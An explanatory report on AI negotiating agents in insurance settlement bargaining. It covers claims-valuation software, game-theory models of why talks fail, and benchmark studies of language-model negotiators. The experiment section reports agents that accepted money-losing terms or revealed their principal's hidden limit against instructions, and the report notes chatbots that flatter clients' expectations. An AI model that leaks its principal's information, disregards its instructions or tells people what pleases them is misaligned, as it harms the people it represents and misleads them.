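# When AI agents settle disputes with each other: brinkmanship, collusion and information leakage in automated bargaining

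## What is settlement bargaining, and where do machines already do it on both sides?

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute without a trial. The plaintiff gives up the right to sue, or drops an existing suit, and the other side, very often an insurance company, pays an agreed sum. Most disputes over money end this way. Smith and Lynch, who both work on the insurers' side of such cases, report in *Negotiation by Design* (2026) that negotiation resolves 99% of the claims that reach litigation and juries hear about 1%.

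People used to do all of this bargaining. An insurer's adjuster, who investigates and prices claims, traded figures by phone and letter with the injured person or a lawyer. Software now does parts of the work for both sides, and one company reports settlements in which its software did everything on the injured person's side. A program that makes, answers and accepts offers on someone's behalf is a *negotiating agent*, and the person or firm it negotiates for is its *principal*.

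### The bargain in numbers

Trial costs give the two sides something to bargain over. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $200,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000 whoever wins. The average award would be $100,000. After trial costs, the plaintiff can expect to keep $80,000, and the insurer can expect to pay $120,000 in total.

If talks fail, the parties go to trial, so trial is each party's *outside option*. A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still prefer to its outside option. The plaintiff accepts anything above $80,000 and the insurer pays anything below $120,000, so any settlement between those figures, known as the *bargaining range*, leaves both better off than a trial would. The total gain from settling, called the *surplus*, is $40,000, which equals the trial costs the two parties avoid.

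The settlement price determines how the two sides split the $40,000 surplus. At $100,000, each side gains $20,000. At $85,000, the plaintiff gains $5,000 and the insurer $35,000, but both still do better than at trial. If talks end without a deal, an outcome called *impasse*, the two sides spend the whole $40,000 on lawyers, expert witnesses and other trial costs.

Let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning and *J* the award, and let *c* and *d* be the trial costs of the plaintiff and the insurer. The settlement range runs from *pJ − c* to *pJ + d*, so its width is *c + d*. Changing the odds or the award moves the range without changing its width. This assumes that both sides put the same odds on the verdict and that neither minds a gamble. A plaintiff who has rent to pay and dreads getting nothing might take much less than $80,000.

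It also shows both reservation values, which real bargainers never see together. An insurer that knew the plaintiff would take $81,000 would have little reason to offer $100,000, so each side hides its own limit and tries to guess the other's.

### How software arrives at an offer

Rule-based valuation software follows rules that people wrote in advance. The best-documented example is Colossus, a program for pricing bodily injuries, because American state regulators spent more than a year examining how the insurer Allstate used it and reported their findings in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). An adjuster typed in the medical details of an injury. The program used about 600 injury profiles and some 10,000 rules to assign severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the gravest injuries. A curve then converted the points into a dollar range for general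 damages, which compensate for harms such as pain that come with no bill. The adjuster entered medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of the fault by hand, and the program added or subtracted accordingly.

Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate refitted the curve to recent settlements, separately for each of 119 regions. The dollar value of a broken wrist therefore depended on what people with comparable injuries had recently settled for in the same area. Colossus itself made no offers. A senior claims employee and the adjuster considered its figure and set a range, and the adjuster negotiated within that range. By the definition above, Colossus is one component of a negotiating agent, and a person supplies the rest.

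A *learning algorithm* has no rules about injuries at all. It picks offers by trial and error from the rewards it receives. In a simple version, the program keeps a list of the offers it may make, say $85,000, $95,000 and $105,000, with a running estimate of what each one earns. It usually makes the offer with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. Suppose an insurer's algorithm offers $95,000 in the case above. If the plaintiff accepts, the insurer has saved $25,000 against the expected cost of a trial; if the plaintiff refuses and sues, it has saved nothing. The program moves its estimate for $95,000 a small step toward whichever result it got:

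new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (result − old estimate)

where *a* is a fraction such as 0.1. After thousands of cases the list favors the offers that paid best, although nobody ever told the program what a plaintiff is or why one might refuse. Algorithms of this type are familiar from online pricing and auctions. None of the claims vendors discussed below describes its product this way, though Allstate's refitting of Colossus also let past settlements shape later offers.

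A *language-model agent* runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and follows written instructions. Its offer is a passage of prose with a number in it. Salient, which sells software to lenders, has an agent that disputes insurers' payments for wrecked cars that still have loans on them. According to Salient's *Flyn*, the agent reads the current state of the claim, reasons about which action would help most, carries it out, observes the result and starts again. It stops to ask for a human's approval before a step with serious consequences.

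Instructions can greatly change the figure this kind of agent produces. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims firm, built a tool that estimated roof damage in about 30 seconds and put its accuracy at 90 to 95%. *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) reports that he then found different prompts could halve or triple the estimate for the same repair. The evidence is a single conference demonstration with no published data. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that two agents will produce similar figures just because they run on similar models, because their principals write the prompts.

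### Pricing and matching before language models

Allstate adopted Colossus in 1995 and 1996. By the time of the examination, it used the program on roughly half of its automobile injury claims and closed more than 90% of those within the range its staff had set. The examiners had data on nearly two million claims and found no institutional pattern of underpayment, but they did not open individual claim files, so they could not vouch for any particular payment. They wanted closer supervision of how Allstate chose past settlements for refitting the curve. Allstate agreed to tell claimants that the program might be used on their claims, and to give adjusters no incentive to settle above or below the program's figure. It also agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states (Claims Journal, 2010), chiefly so that regulators could train people to inspect such software.

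Critics thought the regulators needed to go further. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) warned that insurers could manipulate Colossus and its two main competitors in ways that harm injured people. More than 70% of insurers still use Colossus, according to *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by an employee of a firm that sells technology to lawyers. That figure is secondhand and much less reliable than the regulators' account of Allstate.

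Cybersettle addressed a different part of the problem, the reluctance to name a number first. In 1995 Charlie Brofman, then a trial lawyer, was stuck in talks over a claim with a $1 million demand. Both lawyers knew the case was worth far less, but neither would go first. They wrote their real limits on slips of paper and gave them to a court clerk, who was to tell them if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other and otherwise destroy the slips. The figures were within $1,000. Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration* tells the story and describes the business that Brofman and a partner took online from 1998. They also patented the method in *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2001).

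The procedure is called *blind bidding*. Both sides submit secret figures, and software declares a settlement if the figures overlap or are close enough. On Cybersettle, the insurer entered three offers and the plaintiff's lawyer three demands, one for each round, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained at the time. In the running example, the insurer might enter $85,000, $95,000 and $105,000, and the plaintiff $130,000, $115,000 and $95,000. The first two rounds produce no settlement. In the third, the insurer's offer exceeds the plaintiff's demand, and the program settles the case at the midpoint, $100,000. If all three rounds had failed, neither side would have seen the other's figures.

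New York City began testing the system in February 2004. Michael Aaronson, who ran the claims bureau in the city comptroller's office, said the city had been holding back its best offer in ordinary talks because plaintiffs who went on to sue would treat that offer as a floor. In about 90 days the city settled 200 claims at an average of just over $11,000, against about $27,500 for claims of the same types that went to litigation. Aaronson counted the difference as savings, but some of it probably arose because plaintiffs with strong cases have more reason to reject an early settlement and go to court.

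By the later count in Insurance Thought Leadership, Cybersettle had handled about 200,000 claims worth $1.4 billion in total, or about $7,000 each, so the typical case was small. People on both sides chose every figure, and the machine only compared them.

### Software on the claimant's side

Insurers had pricing software decades before claimants did. EvenUp, which sells AI to plaintiffs' lawyers, has done much to close that gap. Its systems use medical costs, injury severity, court location and the outcomes of earlier cases to write a demand package, the letter and evidence a lawyer sends an insurer to ask for money. Smith and Lynch say that a lawyer who once drafted one letter at a time can now send dozens of packages a week. EvenUp has also pooled settlement results from more than 2,000 law firms, which is relevant to what can be inferred from bargaining data.

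It is uncertain how much this raises settlements. According to Burge and Smith, EvenUp tells prospective customers to expect a 30% increase. Their own information is that the true figure is about half that, and they use 10% in their calculations. Both sources have an interest in the answer, since EvenUp sells the product and Burge and Smith argue that insurers should adopt AI of their own.

EvenUp has moved closer to bargaining. Its voice and text agents handle routine tasks such as confirming medical balances before a settlement, according to LawNext's *EvenUp Launches AI Communication Agents to Handle Routine Tasks in PI Cases* (2026). A broader service, described in EvenUp's *Introducing Pre-Litigation as a Service (PLAAS)*, includes negotiating with insurers. That service combines software with case managers in the United States, so it isn't evidence that software does the negotiating.

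In January 2026, Mighty, a New York company, began offering car-accident victims their own AI agent for free. Its founder, Joshua Schwadron, had earlier sold software to injury lawyers and then run a service tied to a law firm. According to LawNext's *Can AI Agents Settle PI Cases?* (2026), the new platform collected police reports and medical records and estimated the claim's value using expert-written rules and language models. With the user's permission, it then sent the insurer a demand and negotiated, but it passed complicated cases to lawyers. Testimonials on the company's site mentioned settlements of $5,500 to $8,500, which Schwadron called the first injury settlements handled completely by AI.

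The business idea depends on the claimant's outside option, which for a small claim is usually hiring a lawyer. A lawyer who keeps a third of the settlement has to raise the offer by half for the client to break even, so a claimant offered $6,000 without a lawyer would need a $9,000 settlement with one. Mighty also refers users to lawyers who charge nothing unless they improve on the insurer's offer, and it tells insurers that it does this. An insurer that makes a low offer then risks having to negotiate with a lawyer.

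In *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?* (Morgan, 2026), Schwadron goes further, saying that insurers' replies to Mighty often carry a notice that an AI agent may have generated them. By this account, AI is already working on both sides of some claims. No insurer confirms this in either article, and Mighty is the only source for the handful of reported settlements.

By November 2026, Mighty's website described the company's role more modestly. *A well-handled claim is better for everyone*, addressed to adjusters, says that the company does not value claims and asks the insurer for an offer. *How it works*, addressed to users, says that the software either deals with the insurer or drafts messages for the user to send, points out losses that the offer leaves out, and requests an updated figure. Only the user can accept an offer. The product may have changed, or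 only its description, but an agent that asks for a better offer without naming a price bargains less than the January launch suggested.

### Who still chooses the figure

A notice that AI may have written a reply does not show who decided what the reply would offer. Allstate, for example, sends customers about 50,000 messages a day with help from generative AI, according to Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025). In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Denied by an Algorithm*, the company's chief information officer said that the AI now writes the claims emails, but a claims employee still checks them for accuracy. Such an email could accurately carry the notice Schwadron describes even if a human had set every dollar amount in it. Mighty itself now tells adjusters that claims professionals still make the settlement decisions.

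Other insurer-side products are similar. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that CLARA Analytics launched a team of agents in September 2026 that follows an injury claim from first report to resolution. The company says that adjusters keep control of decisions. In the same roundup, Shift Technology cites a 60% automation rate among early users, but that figure covers claims handling in general. The insurer Travelers has a voice agent that its supplier, OpenAI (2026), calls fully autonomous, but its job is to help customers file claims after an accident. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* reports that surveys by state regulators found home and auto insurers also using AI models for settlement amounts, much more often in auto.

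Software most plainly works for both sides in property damage claims, where insurers and repair contractors both use it to prepare estimates. Joe Ledbetter, a developer at the claims-app company Encircle, told Jergler that the two sides' figures are converging as a result. Finch, which makes a product for adjusters hired by policyholders, compared a sample of these adjusters' estimates with insurers' estimates and found that they differed by nearly 50% on average. Both companies have products to sell, and they may be describing different insurance claims.

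On this evidence, a person still approves the figure on at least one side of nearly every insurance settlement, and usually on both. The most likely exceptions are small, routine injury claims like Mighty's, but even there we have evidence for only one of the two machines, and it comes from that machine's owner.

Using software to bargain for both sides carries four risks. The agents may miss a deal that would have helped both principals. Each may commit to a hard position and wait for the other to yield, until both principals end up in court. The agents may also coordinate at the expense of their principals or outsiders, and an agent's offers may reveal the limit its principal wanted to hide.

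## Why do talks fail when a deal would help both sides, and does better prediction cure it?

In the running example, a trial costs the two sides $40,000 that they could have shared by settling. If both know this, it is hard to see why such a case would ever go to trial. The best-known model of bargaining cannot explain why some do, because in that model talks never fail.

### When both sides know everything

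*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two people dividing a pie. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can continue for any number of rounds, but a share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same share today. In a lawsuit, the pie is the surplus, which shrinks during the talks because the lawyers keep billing and the money arrives later.

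Suppose both sides have the same δ, and let *x* be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* today. So the proposer offers exactly δ*x* and keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the surplus. If the insurer proposes first, it keeps about $21,050 of the $40,000 and the case settles at about $98,950. With δ = 0.99, the case settles at about $99,900, so very patient bargainers split the surplus almost evenly.

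The two sides also agree on the first offer. Each can work out what the other would accept next round, so neither learns anything by waiting, and delay only shrinks what they have to share.

Differences in patience between the two sides greatly affect the split. Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the proposer's and responder's discount factors. An insurer with a factor of 0.95 that proposes first to an injured person with a factor of 0.8 takes five-sixths of the surplus and settles at about $86,700. The advantage of moving first is less robust. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players publicly commit to a share before each round at a small cost, and found that the second mover gets the larger share.

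Two negotiating agents that knew both reservation values and reasoned this way would settle at once. So when real talks fail, one of the model's assumptions must not hold. Economists have mostly blamed either private information or optimism.

### Private information

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how talks can fail when one party knows something the other does not. In Bebchuk's version, the defendant knows how likely it is to be found liable, and the plaintiff makes the demand. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining*, reverse these roles in a version that fits injury claims better, where the plaintiff knows how bad the damages are and the defendant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

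Suppose half of plaintiffs expect $60,000 at trial and half expect $140,000, and only the plaintiffs know which group they are in. A trial costs each side $20,000, so the weaker plaintiffs will settle for at least $40,000 and the stronger ones for at least $120,000. The only offers worth considering for the insurer are $40,000, which only the weaker plaintiffs will accept, and $120,000, which both groups will accept.

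| Insurer's offer | Cost with a weaker plaintiff | Cost with a stronger plaintiff | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 (settles) | $160,000 (trial) | $100,000 |
| $120,000 | $120,000 (settles) | $120,000 (settles) | $120,000 |

The insurer offers $40,000, and half the cases go to trial. Each trial wastes $40,000, even though everyone has behaved sensibly. The insurer bears the whole loss. If it could tell the plaintiffs apart, it would offer $40,000 to one group and $120,000 to the other, for an average of $80,000.

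Uncertainty alone does not cause the failure. If the plaintiffs knew no more than the insurer, they would all expect $100,000, and every case could settle between $80,000 and $120,000, as in the running example.

Stronger plaintiffs would like to tell the insurer that their cases are strong, but weaker ones would say the same. Daughety and Reinganum describe a second model, published by Reinganum and Wilde in 1986, in which the plaintiff names the price and the insurer protects itself by refusing high demands more often. With the numbers above, weaker plaintiffs demand $80,000 and always get it. Stronger plaintiffs demand $160,000, and the insurer refuses two-thirds of the time. A weaker plaintiff who bluffed would get $160,000 a third of the time and otherwise $40,000 after trial costs. That averages $80,000, so bluffing gains nothing. A third of all cases still go to court.

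More rounds of haggling do not obviously help, since any talks with a deadline end in a last offer that the other side must take or leave. Sharing evidence does help. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) discusses a model by Sobel in which requiring the defendant to disclose its private information partway through the talks always makes a trial less likely, the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off. Sobel noted that if both sides had to disclose everything before bargaining, they would always settle. But some information, such as how much an injury hurts, is hard to disclose in a way the other side can verify. Private information also blocks sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, in general no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

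### Optimism

Talks can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. In the example of the $200,000 award, suppose the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 65% while the insurer puts it at 40%. The plaintiff expects $130,000 from a verdict, or $110,000 after trial costs, and will settle for no less than that. The insurer expects to pay $80,000, or $100,000 with trial costs, and will offer no more than that, so no settlement is acceptable to both sides.

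In general, a range exists only if

(*p*ₚ − *p*ᵢ) × *J* ≤ *c* + *d*

where *p*ₚ and *p*ᵢ are the plaintiff's and the insurer's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. As before, *J* is the award, and *c* and *d* are the two sides' trial costs. Here the parties can disagree by up to 20 percentage points and still settle. If the plaintiff's estimate were 60% and the insurer's 45%, there would be a narrow range from $100,000 to $110,000. Under a rule that makes the loser pay both sides' trial costs, that range would shrink to between $104,000 and $108,000, because each optimist expects the other to get the bill.

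The two explanations call for different remedies. Daughety and Reinganum point out that in the older models of optimism, the parties would still disagree even if they had all the same information. Disclosure therefore solves the problem of private information but not this kind of optimism. To correct the optimism, someone has to change a party's mind about what the evidence is worth.

Cheaper lawsuits make both problems worse. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that generative AI will send more disputes to trial by cutting the cost of lawyers' work, because those costs give the parties a reason to settle. Halving the trial costs in the 60%-against-45% case leaves no settlement that both sides would accept. Lower costs also reduce settlement when the problem is private information, as in Daughety and Reinganum's version of Bebchuk's model. If expected awards are spread evenly between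 $60,000 and $140,000, the share of cases that settle is the two sides' total trial costs divided by the $80,000 spread, so half settle when costs are $40,000 and a quarter when they are $20,000.

But waste can fall even when more claims go to trial. In this last example, each trial is so much cheaper that the average trial cost per claim falls from $20,000 to $15,000.

### What a forecast can and cannot fix

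Prediction software can sometimes prevent most trials, even when it is far from perfect. The insurer that faces equal numbers of weaker and stronger plaintiffs might use software to sort the claims into two equal piles, one with 30% stronger plaintiffs and one with 70%. The insurer prefers the high offer when stronger plaintiffs make up more than two-thirds of a pile, so it offers $40,000 to the first pile and $120,000 to the second. The share of claims that go to trial falls from 50% to 15%.

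But the same kind of software can also cause trials. Suppose that 70% of all plaintiffs have strong cases. The insurer offers everyone $120,000, and no case goes to court. Now the software sorts the claims into two equal groups, one with 50% strong cases and the other with 90%. The insurer cuts its offer to $40,000 in the 50% group, and the plaintiffs with strong cases refuse, so a quarter of all claims go to trial. The insurer's average cost still falls from $120,000 to $110,000, which gives it a reason to buy the software.

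*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could forecast case outcomes, using 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. At each filing, the model estimated the chances of a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement from what was on the record at that point. On later cases not used in training, it predicted the right outcome 61% of the time, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time. When the model put more than 90% on a win or a loss, it was right 95 to 97% of the time, but it gave a probability that high for only about one filing in twenty.

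Injury cases belong to the most predictable area of law in the study, which is encouraging for claims software. But adding details about the facts, comparable cases, judges and law firms improved forecasts for cases that were already fairly clear and did almost nothing for the hardest ones. Forecasts also did not improve as a case went on and the file grew. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from the law itself or from facts that the parties keep to themselves. If it comes from those private facts, a forecast from the public record does not solve Bebchuk's problem. The study's forecasts also cover only who wins, while many injury claims are mainly about how much money the claimant should get.

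To settle, however, the parties need forecasts that agree, not certainty about the outcome. If both put the odds at 50%, they have a $40,000 range to bargain in, no matter how unpredictable the judge is.

### Who buys the forecast, and who sees it

*Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a company that sells predictions to litigants. Gans assumes that the prediction is always right and that a buyer can prove what it was. The parties can settle before either buys a prediction. A party that buys one can choose whether to show it to the other side.

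A plaintiff who buys a prediction and learns that they will win shows it to the insurer. A plaintiff who learns that they will lose keeps quiet, but the insurer knows about the purchase and infers from the silence that the prediction was unfavorable. Both sides learn the predicted outcome either way. If they start with the same estimate of the odds, they would have settled anyway, so nobody buys the prediction, and they settle early and save the fee.

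Optimists do buy predictions. In the example with odds of 65% and 40%, a prediction turns a certain trial into a settlement at either $200,000 or nothing. The plaintiff, who still believes the odds are 65%, expects $130,000 from that settlement but would net only $110,000 from a trial. The prediction is therefore worth up to $20,000 to the plaintiff, and the same reasoning gives the same value for the insurer. Each would rather the other paid for it. Gans avoids this standoff by assuming that one side has high enough trial costs relative to the other that it buys the prediction and the case settles.

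In this model, prediction cures optimism, but only under strong assumptions. A forecast that is 61% accurate does not settle a disagreement as a perfect one would. Gans also acknowledges leaving out private information. The insurer can draw a conclusion from the plaintiff's silence only if it knows that the plaintiff has seen a prediction, and if only one prediction is available. A plaintiff with access to five tools can run them all and show the insurer the highest figure. Even with one tool, the plaintiff can reword the prompt to get a higher figure, if the answers depend on the prompt as heavily as those of Wieneke's roof-damage tool. A sensible insurer would give a figure chosen this way little weight.

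### When two models agree

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that two parties who accept the same data, or the same way of sampling cases, cannot both keep models that differ substantially. Nobody can observe the "true" probability that a particular plaintiff will win, because the case happens only once, but the parties can test their models on the cases where the predictions differ. Suppose one model gives the plaintiff about a 65% chance of winning and the other about 40% in each of the same 1,000 past cases. If plaintiffs won 420 of them, the first model was badly wrong about that group and its owner has to correct it. Repeating this process brings the two models together on almost every case, and both owners can see that the resulting models are better than the original ones.

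Insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers mostly do not share data with each other. EvenUp's pooled settlements all come from people who had lawyers, while an insurer's files also include people who settled without one. Suppose the plaintiff's tool values an injury at $130,000 and the insurer's tool values it at $80,000. Each figure may be an accurate average for the claims behind it, but the gap between them removes the bargaining range, just as it did for the two optimists. More cases of the same kind would make both sides surer of their figures without bringing the figures any closer. Prediction could therefore entrench a dispute, because a lawyer whose figure is based on thousands of cases has more reason to hold out than one relying on a hunch.

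The parties could test both models on a common set of closed cases, but verdicts are much scarcer than settlements. Settlement amounts also depend on how well each side bargained, so a model that predicts them well may still predict court awards poorly.

Even models trained on the same data may predict different outcomes. Lera and colleagues trained a simple model and a richer one on the same cases. Their predictions differed for 3% of filings in the clearest group and 45% in the hardest, where their accuracy was similar. These rates probably overstate the obstacle to settlement. When three outcomes are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the probabilities can change which one ranks first, but it does not remove a bargaining range.

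### Clients and their chatbots

Most clients get their forecasts from a general chatbot, and lawyers complained about this repeatedly in 2026. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve because it gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and makes them second-guess their lawyers. An article in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) describes clients who arrive having already imagined how their case will end. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that some clients of an Ohio firm have relied on AI advice to tell its lawyers what result to expect, even when the lawyers advised otherwise. That firm and one in Ontario now cover AI use in their agreements with new clients.

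A chatbot might plausibly overestimate an award for two reasons. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* warns that chatbots' answers often draw on verdicts that made headlines, which are unusually large. A chatbot may also tend to agree with whoever is asking. A federal judge in Connecticut, quoted in Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*, said that generative AI "aims to please." The error can prevent a settlement without being enormous. If a chatbot persuades the plaintiff in the running example that the award would be $300,000 rather than $200,000, at the same 50% odds, the lowest acceptable settlement rises from $80,000 to $130,000, which is more than the insurer's maximum of $120,000.

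These are lawyers' impressions, and lawyers have some interest in discouraging clients from consulting a free competitor. None of these accounts measures how far expectations rose or counts the settlements that failed. By contrast, Jax Daily Record's *AI and mediation* recommends valuation tools that compare a case with thousands of verdicts and settlements, because they keep clients from being overconfident. Both views could be right, since a tool built on thousands of similar cases should be less misleading than a few famous verdicts. The worry for automated bargaining is that an agent takes its limit from its principal, so one told to refuse anything below $130,000 will miss the deal however well it negotiates.

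### Who keeps the surplus

In *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024), the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller considers what would happen if prediction worked and both sides could see the whole bargaining range. He doubts that they would split the surplus equally, even if negotiating cost little. Large companies have more data, can afford specialized tools and can spread the expense over thousands of negotiations, so they would learn more about their opponents than their opponents learn about them. They would also use software to improve their own outside options and worsen other people's. The weaker party would then lose no matter what it did, as in a chess endgame against an engine.

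Bebchuk's model partly supports this argument. An insurer that knew every plaintiff's limit would offer $40,000 to the weaker plaintiffs and $120,000 to the stronger ones. Every case would settle, but the insurer would keep the entire surplus, so better prediction can end impasse and still leave plaintiffs no better off than at trial. The even split in Rubinstein's model depends on the other side being able to make a counteroffer, which a company can prevent by making only take-it-or-leave-it offers.

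The essay's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Its main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using Pactum's chatbot to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. The chatbot offered suppliers a fixed menu, such as longer notice before termination in return for a discount. It reached agreement with 64% of the participating suppliers and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. More than a third did not agree, and Eidenmüller notes that Walmart was using the menu partly to find out what its suppliers wanted. A company that still has to find this out will sometimes make an offer the other side refuses, as the insurer did with its $40,000 offer.

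Weaker parties can also get their own tools, such as Mighty's agent for accident victims. Whether these tools are enough depends on how much the insurer already knows about the victim and whether it will consider a counteroffer.

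## What happens when two AI agents bargain in experiments?

In Rubinstein's and Bebchuk's models, bargainers calculate without mistakes, but language-model agents do make them. Since 2025, several research teams have measured these mistakes by running thousands of negotiations in which they knew both sides' limits. When a deal is possible, current agents nearly always reach one. How well the deal serves their principals varies far more, and depends partly on which model the other side uses.

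### Do agents reach the deals that exist?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had agents bargain as a seller, who makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer, who resells it for $60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is strong, averaging 80 units, or weak, averaging 40. With the best order quantity, they can share an expected profit of about $2,160 when demand is strong and $960 when it is weak. A buyer with strong demand therefore has a reason to claim that it is weak and pay less, much as a plaintiff with a weak case has a reason to act like one with a strong case.

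The agents exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. Their instructions also state how impatient each side is, expressed as a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 per round.

Liang and Xu's benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and correctly updates those beliefs after every move. In this equilibrium, a buyer who goes first orders the quantity that fits its true demand, and the seller accepts at once. A seller who goes first makes an offer that only a buyer with strong demand would accept. If demand is weak, the buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Every negotiation ends in a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average.

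Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves 240 times. They reached a deal in 98.9% of these 2,160 negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available profit, but took 2.98 rounds on average. After subtracting the cost of delay, Liang and Xu calculate that the agents kept 66.2% of the profit, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

Delay reduces the value of a deal only through the discount factors. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 16%. Two programs can finish a round in seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the 0.4 factor as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. It would be more realistic if an adjuster or a client had to approve every offer.

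Much of the delay starts with the sellers' opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. An insurer facing equal numbers of plaintiffs who would settle for $40,000 and for $120,000 would make the same mistake by offering $80,000. Weaker plaintiffs would get $40,000 more than they needed, and stronger ones would refuse. If $80,000 were the final offer, it would cost the insurer $120,000 on average, as much as settling with everyone, and half the cases would still go to trial. The agents in the experiment could recover from a poor opening because they had nine more rounds.

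The game's design also contributes a lot to the high agreement rate. Some deal always profits both sides, and a party that refuses every offer gets nothing. In Bebchuk's model, a plaintiff who refuses can still go to trial, and the insurer finds it cheaper on average to risk a trial than to offer enough to settle every case. So the 98.9% agreement rate does not show that agents can overcome the problem that sends lawsuits to trial.

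Agents made bad deals more often than they missed good ones. In 138 of the 2,136 agreements, one side accepted terms on which it should have expected to lose money, despite instructions to refuse them. GPT-4o-mini did this in 36% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Both are older models that answer without reasoning step by step first. The three strongest models never did it. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn by reselling the goods. This is harder to check than whether a price covers the seller's costs. A simple program that checks the arithmetic before an agent accepts would catch these errors.

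### Agreement is a poor measure of skill

When two agents bargain, it is hard to tell which one caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced one side with a simulator that used fixed rules, with some randomness, to decide when to concede, accept or walk away. A language model only put the simulator's moves into words. Each of 13 agents haggled with the simulator over a price in the same 1,800 cases. In a third of the cases, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

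Twelve of the 13 agents closed more than 93% of the possible deals. GPT-4o-mini was again the exception, at 52%. In about 7,800 attempts where no deal was possible, an agent accepted a price beyond its limit only once.

But agents that closed nearly every deal got very different prices. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the bargaining range on average, counting failed talks as zero. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but captured 52%. If the same percentages held for the $40,000 range in the running example, the difference would be nearly $7,000 a case. A crude rule that always conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit closed as many deals as Doubao and captured 39%.

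Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better information about the other side would help. After each round, they gave some agents the statistically correct odds on the simulator's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and the best possible play, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the odds than without them. When Opus 4.7 learned the true values, the gap disappeared. So an insurer's agent might gain little from learning that a plaintiff has a 70% chance of being the stronger type, but a great deal from learning the plaintiff's actual limit.

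Agents can also reach agreement by being generous. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded colored chips over nine turns. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and $1, so a player who valued a blue chip at 20 cents could profit by selling it to one who valued it at 90. The people kept their gains as real money. The models played from the same starting positions, as did a program built for the game, which calculated which trade would earn it the most, given the chance that another player would accept.

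With three colors, the people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they traded differently. The people tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the language models often offered several chips for one, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the model readily accepted. The purpose-built program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but it still achieved the most, between 74% and 80% depending on the number of colors.

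The models' eagerness also led them to trade early, which often used up chips they needed for a better offer later. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer on a plaintiff's behalf could make the same mistake on a larger scale, because a plaintiff can settle a claim only once.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents bargaining over a simulated house sale settled on prices that favored the buyer. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept anything above $225,000. People who had played the same game earlier typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the range. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself 100 times, settled at medians between $225,000 and $228,500. With two of the models, the typical seller got none of the $10,000 between the two limits. The buyers anchored their offers at the seller's limit,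 and several of the models, when selling, often revealed that limit early, against their instructions.

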